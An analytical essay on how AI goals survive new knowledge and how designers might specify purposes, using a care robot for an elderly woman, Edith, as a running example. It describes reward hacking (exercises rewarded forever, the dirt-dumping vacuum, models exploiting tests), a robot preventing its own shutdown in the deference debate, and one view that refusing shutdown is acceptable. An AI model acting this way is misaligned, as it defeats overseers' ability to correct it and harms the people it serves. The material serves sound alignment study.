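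If this argument worked, it would show that learning can give an agent a new goal, not just a new reading of the old one. The problem is the second step. It is true of instrumental goals, but if it is also true of the goal we have been calling terminal, then that goal was never terminal. The higher value was the terminal goal, and Bostrom's argument for keeping one's goals applies to it instead. If the higher value also needs a basis, the demand for reasons never ends, and no terminal goal can meet it. The same demand made it seem impossible for a purpose to be a terminal goal.

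It is also doubtful that the AI's opinion of its goal would determine what it does. A machine could conclude that philosophers would find no basis for making paperclips and still make them, just as Bensinger's machine could understand what people meant and not care. Totschnig's argument requires an agent whose judgements about value control what it pursues.

People may change their final goals as their understanding changes. Totschnig gives the example of someone who devotes herself to a political cause for years and then gives it up for her family. Defenders of fixed goals say that such a person never had a single final goal, because evolution left us with a jumble of instincts and social influences. Totschnig admits that this is sometimes true but thinks people also reorient their lives because they have changed their minds about where value comes from. He mentions four possible sources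 of value (the objective world, reason, the agent's evolution and the agent's own will) and expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever is right. This is least convincing for the agent's own will. If a machine's will is already set on paperclips, learning that value comes from its will would seem to confirm its goal.

### Does every new fact change the goal?

Villarreal argues more broadly that the meaning of a goal depends on everything the agent associates with it, so any knowledge the agent can use in its plans must change what the goal means. He imagines a superintelligent version of the agent that looks for yellow cheese in a computer game. A simple agent has no notion of anything outside the maze, but the superintelligent one understands that the cheese is part of a piece of software and might get more cheese by building a new virtual maze. Villarreal concludes that very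 intelligent agents can't have very simple goals.

The example shows a richer description of the goal. When the office machine learns that its supplier closes early on Fridays, the same boxes of clips still count toward its goal. People can use the word "meaning" to include every association a goal has, and in that sense the machine's goal does change, but the supplier's hours still don't affect which boxes count. An agent can also know a great deal about a simple condition. A mathematician looking for a prime number larger than any yet known may use elaborate theory, but what would satisfy her is easy to explain to a child. If the simple agent would accept cheese in a new maze, then the cleverer agent has found another way to get what both of them want.

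One commenter asked Villarreal which way he expected goals to shift as intelligence grows, for example whether more intelligent agents would be less kind. He couldn't name a direction, but he expected agents with similar intelligence and surroundings to end up with similar goals. That may be true of the agents people build, since they learn from human language and culture. But it is a claim about how such agents develop, and his account of meaning isn't enough to support it.

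### Translating a utility function

An agent that has replaced its ontology needs a way to apply its old goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, it may no longer recognise atoms, and then its utility function has nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

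One way round the problem is to give the agent a goal about its own sensory inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build agents care about what happens in the world, and an agent that wants certain inputs may tamper with whatever supplies them.

His own method is to translate. Let O₀ be the old ontology and O₁ the new one. Each has a finite number of states, along with rules for how the agent's actions lead from state to state and what the agent observes in each. The method looks for a map, φ, that takes each new state *s* to the old states *t* that it might correspond to, with a probability for each. The new utility function is then:

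U₁(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) × U₀(t)

To choose φ, the method also looks for a map back from old states to new ones. Good maps let each ontology simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old ontology, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back, we should get something close to what the new ontology predicts directly. The two ontologies should also agree about what the agent will observe. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and has a program search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

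He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Under this map the right end gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

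The result is less reassuring if the agent's goal was to stand on the second square from the left. The same map then gives the five new squares utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The agent now values standing on the middle square about half as much as standing on the second, although nothing in its old goal implied this.

The utility an agent assigns to a newly discovered state can change what it does. Imagine a machine whose ontology has two states, "diamond" with a utility of 1 and "none" with a utility of 0. It then learns of diamond-like carbon, in which some atoms bond as they do in diamond and others as they do in graphite. Suppose it can either have diamond-like carbon for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of a diamond and a 60% chance of nothing. If it maximizes expected utility, it will choose the diamond-like carbon when it assigns that state a utility above 0.4, and the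 gamble when it assigns less.

| | One translation | Another translation |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of diamond-like carbon | 0.5 | 0 |
| Utility of nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of the certain option | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected utility of the gamble | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Choice | The certain option | The gamble |

Both translations assign the same utilities as the old function to getting diamonds and to getting nothing. If *m* is the utility of the new material, the machine should take the certain option whenever *m* is more than 0.4, but the old goal doesn't determine *m*. Choosing between the translations means choosing an interpretation of the old goal, even though it looks like a technical question about two lists of numbers.

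de Blanc's method would set *m* according to how closely the new material behaves like a diamond in the old model. The answer would depend on what the machine can do and observe. The material might pass for diamond if the machine tests things by scratching glass, but not if it looks for sparkle. Similar behaviour is a sensible clue to what the goal was about, but it isn't conclusive, because whoever wanted the diamond may not have cared about either test. de Blanc is modest about the method. He calls it ad hoc, says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies, and assumes that the agent's senses and actions stay the same.

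*Model-based Utility Functions* instead proposes that the designer write specifications and the agent match them to objects in whatever model it learns. The agent then doesn't need to translate an old list of states, but it would still have to decide whether diamond-like carbon matches the specification for a diamond.

Letting the agent decide is also risky. Petersen warns in *Machines learning values* that an agent may adopt a way of dividing up the world because it makes the agent's goals look closer to being achieved, and that this is hard to distinguish from adopting one because it is useful. A machine with a shed full of diamond-like carbon would look much more successful if *m* were 1. Wanting to preserve its goal wouldn't stop the machine from setting *m* to 1, because that value is consistent with everything the goal had already settled.

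### Intelligence and goals

These problems bear on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a complex goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. One of his arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could attach an oracle to an ordinary human-level AI with any goal, G. The AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best achieved G. The combination would be a superintelligent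 agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible has to deny that people could build an oracle.

Armstrong also argues against the view that all superintelligent machines would converge on the same few goals. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. A self-improving AI would try to keep its goals, for Omohundro's reasons, and if it suspected that greater intelligence would change them, it would do everything it could to prevent this. Believers in convergence have to claim that all such efforts would fail, and also explain why the failures would lead to the same goals.

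This is a strong case that such agents are possible, and Totschnig's argument about meaning barely weakens it. But Armstrong says he is discussing which agents can exist, not how one agent's goals change as it becomes more intelligent. He also sets aside the problem of how an agent's symbols get their meaning. That problem returns when the human-level AI asks the oracle which action would produce the most paperclips, because the answer depends on whether useless ones count.

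Some people hold the intermediate view that goals tend to change as intelligence grows but don't all converge. They call the relation between intelligence and goals "oblique". One of their arguments is that an agent's beliefs and values can be hard to separate. Suppose the office machine has to choose a supplier before it knows whether there will be a strike, which it considers 50% likely. Supplier A is worth 10 without a strike and 0 with one, while B is worth 0 without a strike and 8 with one. The expected value is 5 for A and 4 for B. Another machine thinks there is a 2/3 chance of no strike, but it values anything that arrives without a strike half as much. For this machine, the expected value is 2/3 × 5 ≈ 3.3 for A and 1/3 × 8 ≈ 2.7 for B. The two machines will always place the same orders, although they differ in both beliefs and values.

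The example shows that we can't always infer an agent's goal from its conduct, but not that the goal changes when the agent learns. The argument from ontology supports the intermediate view better. "Paperclip" is a natural category for an agent with roughly human intelligence, but it may be an awkward one for an agent that thinks in terms of fundamental physics, and nobody has found a satisfactory general way to translate between the two. One critic replied that failing to find a method so far is weak evidence that there isn't one. The intermediate view is also about what is likely, so it is compatible with Armstrong's claim about what is possible.

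*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) more firmly rejects the separation of intelligence and values, and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence always involves values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for organisms, but a machine with a different history might be an exception. The argument also gives a reason to think ontological crises may be less common than de Blanc's examples imply. If an agent's needs shape what it learns, a machine that wants clips has good reason to keep a good concept of a clip even as it learns about atoms, just as chemists can still recognise teacups.

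Everyone in this debate has to guess what a very different kind of mind would be like. Totschnig complains that his opponents picture future AI as a version of today's machines, which he says have a narrow and fixed understanding of the world. Segerdahl (2022), a research ethicist who discussed Totschnig's paper on his blog, suspects that the whole debate follows a norm of projecting the right human self-image onto future AI, and asks whether that is a meaningful aim. His doubt is a reason to give the worked cases more weight than anyone's picture of a superintelligence.

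### Purposes, things and old theories

A goal stated as a purpose can give a machine a standard for settling some questions that a goal stated only as a thing's name or shape leaves open. Suppose the machine's owner wanted diamonds for drilling through rock. If the machine's goal is that the drill gets through the rock, it can test diamond-like carbon on rock to see how well it works. If its goal is that people can hold their papers together, a planet of clip-shaped objects with no people on it would fail to achieve that goal.

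A purpose can depend on a theory that turns out to be false. For centuries, European doctors bled their patients to balance four fluids called humours. Imagine three agents from that period who later learn modern medicine. One wants to draw a pint of blood from each patient, another wants to balance the humours, and the last wants patients to get well. The agent that wants to draw blood can carry on as before, because modern medicine doesn't change what counts as a pint of blood. The agent that wants to balance the humours has an ontological crisis, because there are no such humours to balance. The agent that wants patients to get well keeps its goal but stops bleeding most of them.

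So a purpose doesn't always survive new knowledge better than a thing does. Whether a goal survives depends on whether its terms still apply after the theory changes. Surviving intact isn't always good, either. The agent that draws blood keeps its goal even though any reason a doctor had for giving it no longer holds.

An intent has an advantage over a thing or a function because the machine can sometimes ask the person whose intent it is. If the owner is still alive, she can say whether diamond-like carbon will do, even if she had never heard of it when she gave the order. If she has died, the machine faces Totschnig's choice between what she had in mind and what she would have had in mind if she had known more chemistry.

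A standing concern can cover new cases without its content changing. Someone who cares about whoever is suffering, and who then learns that fish feel pain, has a reason to care about fish, whereas someone who cares only about the animals on a list would need a new list. However, "suffering" may have borderline cases. If scientists found a creature whose states resembled pain in some ways but not others, a compassionate agent would have to decide how much those states mattered, and it could know everything about the creature's nerves and still be unsure.

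## How should a designer write a fixed objective that is about a purpose?

A designer who wants a machine to serve a purpose has to give it that purpose in some form. Suppose a company is building a care robot for Edith, who is 82 and lives alone, and the robot's purpose is to keep her well. The company could fix any of these:

- a target state, by defining what counts as Edith being well and scoring the robot on it
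- a reference, by making the robot's objective whatever Edith wants and leaving the robot to learn what that is
- a text, by training the robot on an account of what the company wants and why
- only a starting point, by giving the robot some goals and letting it derive others that can outlive them

The company can't foresee everything that will happen to Edith. Nobody there thought about weddings, for instance, but her granddaughter is getting married in June, three hours' drive away. Going would tire Edith and make her miss two days of exercises.

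### Scoring a target state

A reward function gives each state of the world a number, and the agent looks for the behaviour that gets the highest average number. Designers often reward means as well as ends to help the agent learn faster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even slightly confusing the two can lead to the worst possible result.

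In reinforcement learning, a state's reward is how good it is to be in that state, and its value is roughly how much reward one can expect from there onwards. Someone who sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream can't tell whether she likes vegetables or just thinks they are healthy. If she would really prefer ice cream, a helpful assistant should look for a healthier kind, but an assistant that mistakes the means for the end will cook more vegetables.

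Their toy environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a "common state" and has to pass through an "instrumental goal" to reach a "terminal goal". Applied to Edith, with illustrative numbers, it could look like this:

| State | True reward per day | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Edith needs no treatment | 0 | She has a 1 in 100 chance each day of a fall, after which she starts exercises |
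| She does painful exercises | −1 | The robot either completes the course or repeats it the next day |
| She recovers | 100 | The next day she needs no treatment |

If the robot treats every fall properly, recoveries are 102 days apart on average. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 points in that time, or about 0.97 a day. Suppose the company knows that exercises lead to recovery and awards 5 points for them instead of −1. Treating every fall properly then earns 105/102 ≈ 1.03 a day, but repeating the exercises forever earns 5 a day. So the robot keeps Edith exercising and never lets her recover. By the true reward it scores −1 a day, the lowest possible score.

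Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by how far the company's function r̂ has moved from the true reward r towards the value function V:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

In Edith's case, any β above about 0.02 traps the robot. They prove that any fixed β, however small, traps the agent in the toy environment if the terminal goal's reward is large enough and the agent's chances to reach the goal are rare enough. They expect trouble in other environments where the agent can't often visit the states with high reward but can often visit some state that has high value and a reward well below average.

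A company that learns its reward function from people's choices could make this mistake without noticing. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a program infers the reward function on the assumption that people prefer clips containing more reward. But people also care about what the behaviour in a clip will lead to. A nurse might prefer a clip that ends with Edith starting her exercises, even though the exercises hurt. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose in this way between single steps from the same starting point, the program will learn the value function, given enough data.

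Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward function had to use a ladder to get a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The proof covers only the toy environment, though, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real environments.

Edith's case goes wrong partly because the true reward treats wellness as an event. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) mentions a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so it repeatedly dumps the same dirt and cleans it up again. A robot that earns points for recoveries likewise has a reason to let Edith fall. The company could instead treat her wellness as a standing concern and award 100 points for every day she is well. Even with 5 points for exercises, the robot would then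 do best to finish them quickly and prevent further falls.

The company would still have to define a day on which Edith is well. If the definition is normal blood pressure and 3,000 steps, the robot may lose two days' points over the wedding, so it will advise her not to go. The score doesn't include her wish to see her granddaughter married, and nothing she says can change the definition. At least her family can read the definition and predict the advice.

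### Pointing to what Edith wants

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that machines should try to find out what people's objectives are instead of optimising an objective that someone has specified. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind this approach:

- The robot's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
- At first, the robot is uncertain what those preferences are.
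- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, turned this idea into what researchers now call an assistance game. It works as follows:

1. Chance selects a starting state and a value of θ, which represents what the robot doesn't know about the person's reward function. The person observes θ. The robot knows only how likely each value was.
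2. The person and the robot each observe the state and choose an action, and then each sees what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
4. The world moves to a new state, the robot updates its probabilities for θ, and the game returns to step 2.

The robot's objective of maximising the person's reward is fixed, like the goal of the machine with the sealed envelope, except that the details are in Edith's head instead of on a note. Maximising her reward is different from copying her wants. If Edith wants coffee every morning, the robot should bring her coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

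Because both players receive the same reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples. A clip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she acts as though the robot weren't there, she makes two clips. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 clips, which are worth 46.8. But if both understand that making one of each signals hardly any preference, she can make one of each instead. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

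So what an action reveals depends on how the person chooses her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the robot's beliefs depend on the person's entire policy and not just on the action it sees. For example, Edith might say about the wedding, "I don't want to be any trouble." If she is equally likely to say this whether or not she wants to go, the robot can't learn from it which is true. The robot therefore needs a realistic model of her, and its designer can't expect that model to be exactly right. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests assistants that ask clarifying questions, and gives each one a model of the user that differs from the simulated user it has to help.

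The robot can handle the wedding as long as the possible values of θ include ones on which Edith wants to go. Suppose that taking her is worth 10 if she wants to go and −20 if she doesn't, and that the robot is 60% sure she does. As with the envelope, the robot should find out first, because asking her and doing as she says has an expected value of 6, compared with −2 for driving her there without asking and 0 for doing nothing.

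Assistance games are hard to solve, so researchers long used them only for very simple tasks. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures they had in mind. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant reduced the person's building actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 70.8% to 79.8%. It also learned from corrections. When it had built some walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest itself. Real participants rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. But a house in Minecraft is a definite arrangement of blocks, so these results don't show whether the method would work for something like Edith's wellbeing.

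### When the robot has learned enough

Asking is worthwhile only if Edith knows something the robot doesn't. Suppose the robot becomes 99% sure that she wants to go to the wedding. Driving her there without asking now has an expected value of 9.7. If her answer is wrong with probability *e*, asking has an expected value of 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot does better not to ask if she is wrong more than about 2% of the time. When the robot was only 60% sure, asking was best unless she was wrong more than 43% of the time.

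The same reasoning applies to an off switch. A robot that is unsure what Edith wants has a reason to let her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that its plan is bad for her. Researchers at MIRI object that this reason may not last. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the objection and prints an exchange about it between Russell and Yudkowsky. In Edith's case, the objection would be:

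1. The robot defers to Edith because her behaviour carries information about its objective.
2. It could get the same information by watching and questioning her.
3. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer.
4. It can foresee this now, so it already has a reason to keep her from switching it off.

This is most worrying if the robot is learning the wrong thing. Suppose the company's learning rule counts only Edith's requests about the house, and the robot concludes that she wants either as much warmth or as much quiet as possible, with equal probability. It has been turning her friends away at the door, so she reaches for the switch. The robot might score its options like this:

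| Option | If she wants warmth | If she wants quiet | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, and act on the guess | 10 or 0 | 0 or 10 | 5 |
| Let her switch it off and look after herself | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stop her, find out which it is, then act | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The robot does better by letting Edith switch it off than by guessing, and the argument that such a robot will defer rests on this. But it does better still by stopping her from switching it off and finding out the answer. Her friends' visits don't appear in any column, so the robot can learn everything it is uncertain about and still not let her friends in.

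Russell replies that a robot could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given zero probability to everything else. A robot with a broad range of hypotheses would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It would also announce its plans and give people a chance to switch it off, unless it was already certain what they would decide. Even if the designers left out the truth, people would still probably do far better than by their own efforts, as long as the robot's hypotheses included one that would give them 99.9% as much of what they want.

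Yudkowsky answers that the robot can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, because it defers only as long as it expects to find evidence that would resolve its doubts. He also expects that any learning rule we currently know how to state would settle on a goal far from what people value.

So Yudkowsky and Russell disagree mainly about whether anyone can write a learning rule that ends up close enough to the truth. Yudkowsky gives a forecast, not a proof. But Russell's 99.9% measures how good the outcome is, which a company can't judge by checking how closely the learned function resembles the true one. In the exercise example, a function only about 2% of the way from reward to value led to the worst possible outcome.

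Some researchers think it is fine for a robot to refuse to be switched off if it has correctly learned what is good for people. They compare the robot to a parent who ignores a toddler's angry wish that the parent were dead. But Edith isn't a toddler, and a robot that has learned the wrong thing would refuse just as firmly.

The robot could also learn exactly what Edith wants and still not keep her well, since she might want to stop taking her heart medicine. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that machines should also reason about which ends are good, because people sometimes want to do things that aren't good. They think this would explain why uncertainty about our ends matters and what kind of uncertainty a machine needs. Their objection matters to a designer whose purpose is Edith's health and not her preferences.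 But a robot that overruled her for her own good would need a standard for her good, and the company would have to find a way to give it one.

### Giving the robot reasons

A company can also explain its purposes in ordinary language and train a model on the explanation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The constitution relies more on principles than on rigid rules, but it absolutely prohibits some actions, such as helping to make biological weapons.

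Anthropic published the first version of Claude's constitution in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had difficulty applying the earlier instructions to new situations. Anthropic wants models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

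The wedding shows why reasons might help. Compare these two instructions for Edith's robot:

- Make sure Edith does her exercises at ten every morning.
- Make sure Edith does her exercises at ten every morning, because staying mobile lets her see people and look after herself.

A robot with only the first instruction has no basis for making an exception, so it might interrupt the ceremony at ten. If it also has the reason, it can work out that the exercises are for things like weddings, and it could suggest doing them early or skipping them for two days.

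However, the stated reason for a rule may be incomplete. If Edith's doctor also chose ten o'clock because she should exercise soon after taking a tablet, a robot that knows only about mobility may move the exercises to a time that is bad for her. The more freely a robot departs from a rule to serve the rule's stated purpose, the more harm an incomplete statement can do. This is a good argument for keeping a few rules absolute where a mistake would be disastrous, even if the robot thinks it has found an exception.

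Training also doesn't guarantee that the model will adopt the purpose described in the text. Models have exploited tests even after recognising that doing so defeated the tests' purpose, so a robot might explain correctly why Edith's mobility matters and still do whatever scored well in training.

The difficulty with the earlier guidelines is a reason to try explanations, but it isn't evidence that explanations work better. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on rules and another on the same rules with reasons. They could compare the two on cases the rules don't cover and cases in which following a rule would defeat its purpose. A third copy, trained on the rules and unrelated text of the same length as the reasons, would show whether the extra text alone made a difference. The tests should also include cases in which the reason seems to justify an exception but the rule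 is right, since a model could otherwise do well just by breaking rules more often.

A designer can also address the off switch directly in the text. Anthropic wants its models not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, and it lists this first in its summary of the properties it wants them to have. A care robot built this way would let Edith's daughter switch it off even if it was confident that she was making a mistake, whether or not it had anything left to learn from her. But if she switched it off by mistake on a night when Edith needed help, the robot would do nothing.

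### Letting goals outlive their reasons

All three designs try to keep something fixed, but the AI researcher Pei Wang doubts that an intelligent machine can keep all its later goals tied to the ones it started with. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he describes NARS, a reasoning system that receives "original" goals from outside and derives others from them, much as agents form subgoals in Hobbs and Gordon's theory.

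NARS uses each new goal to adjust a number that measures how desirable an event is, given all the goals the system has considered. It pursues only events for which this number is high, because acting on each new goal at once might defeat a more important one. It treats a derived goal independently of the goal it came from, and may keep pursuing it after the original goal is gone.

Suppose Edith's robot starts with the goal of keeping her well, learns that walking is good for her and derives the goal of getting her to walk every day. Then she breaks her ankle. If the robot used the formula for expected utility, walking would lose its value as soon as the robot believed it was harmful, as penicillin did in Yudkowsky's example. In a system like NARS, the goal of getting her to walk might persist for a while and work against the goal it came from. Wang calls this "goal alienation".

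He argues that it is inevitable in any truly intelligent system:

1. An intelligent system has limited knowledge and resources.
2. So it can't always remember where each goal came from and check that the goal still serves its original purpose.
3. So some derived goals will carry on after they have stopped serving that purpose, and may even defeat it.

A designer could allow only derived goals that provably serve the original ones, but Wang thinks this would produce a conventional computer program with no intelligence. He also credits goal alienation with much that people admire in one another. Music and games were probably once means to other ends, and many of the people who achieve the most in science or sport enjoy the activity for its own sake.

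Wang is probably right that some drift is unavoidable, but a designer doesn't have to accept all of it. The robot could check some of its derived goals without proving that every one is safe. For example, it could review its ten most time-consuming goals once a week, and any goal concerning Edith's legs when she injures a leg. An agent that uses probabilities can also choose means without proving that they will work.

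The argument is about what an agent with limited resources will actually pursue, so it also doesn't show that a fixed terminal goal is incoherent. People's enjoyment of music is a poor guide here too, because a person who comes to love music for its own sake gains something, but Edith may gain nothing if her robot comes to value walking for its own sake.

It is hard to predict what such a robot would do about the wedding. It might have come to value making Edith laugh and be the first to suggest going, or it might refuse to let her miss a walk. Wang concludes that controlling a system's original goals isn't enough, because its experience matters too. The company would therefore have to think about the robot's first years as well as its starting goals.

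Goal alienation resembles the mistake that Marklund and colleagues study, since both turn a means into an end. But their agent maximises a single score and will stay in the trap forever. Wang's system has many competing goals and penalises those that use up resources or conflict with the rest, so another goal may eventually interrupt the walking. Competition doesn't guarantee that the system will put Edith's health first, though.

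### Combining the designs

The company can combine these methods. It could fix the robot's objective as Edith's wellbeing over the rest of her life, including how she wants to live. Her blood pressure, her requests and the company's written reasons could then count as evidence about that objective, without any of them being the objective. A separate rule could require the robot to stop when Edith or her daughter tells it to, whatever it believes about her wellbeing.

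With this design, the robot could infer from the written reasons that the wedding might be worth two missed days of exercise, and then ask Edith. If she said she didn't want to be trouble, it could ask again in a different way. This seems better than a definition of wellness alone, because the robot can discover that it has misunderstood something. The company would still have to decide how much each kind of evidence counts, and what to do when Edith wants something that is bad for her. It would also have to revise the description of wellbeing if new medical knowledge changed what its terms applied to.

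### Hitting the chosen target

Choosing an objective is a different problem from building a machine that pursues it. Some AI safety researchers think most of the difficulty is in directing a powerful mind at any target at all. They expect the first such minds to be tangles of mechanisms, with no clearly separate goal for designers to set, and they think what such a mind ends up pursuing will depend on how it resolves the conflicts between those mechanisms.

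They use the task of making as many diamonds as possible to isolate this problem, because diamonds raise fewer questions about what people value than Edith's wellbeing does. Solving it would require knowing how to build a mind that reliably pursued diamonds, even after thinking about its own goals. A training method that made an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations wouldn't be enough.

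*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* prints an exchange in which Yudkowsky makes a similar point about paperclips. Designers can train a system to make a webcam image look a certain way, but he says they don't know how to direct it at the actual paperclips. Russell objects that this applies to deep learning and not to all AI, since programmers can state an objective explicitly in some other kinds of system, and future AI may combine the two. Yudkowsky accepts that people can train some powerful systems to appear to pursue simple goals in artificial environments that the programmers fully understand. The Minecraft assistant fits that description because its programmers could compare every block with the intended house, but they couldn't do the same with Edith's life.

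So even a perfect description of her wellbeing might not give the company the robot it wants. In training, the robot might learn to seek Edith's thanks instead of her health. It would pass most tests, because she usually thanks it for looking after her. The company might notice the difference only when the robot had to do something unwelcome, such as telling her that she could no longer see well enough to drive.
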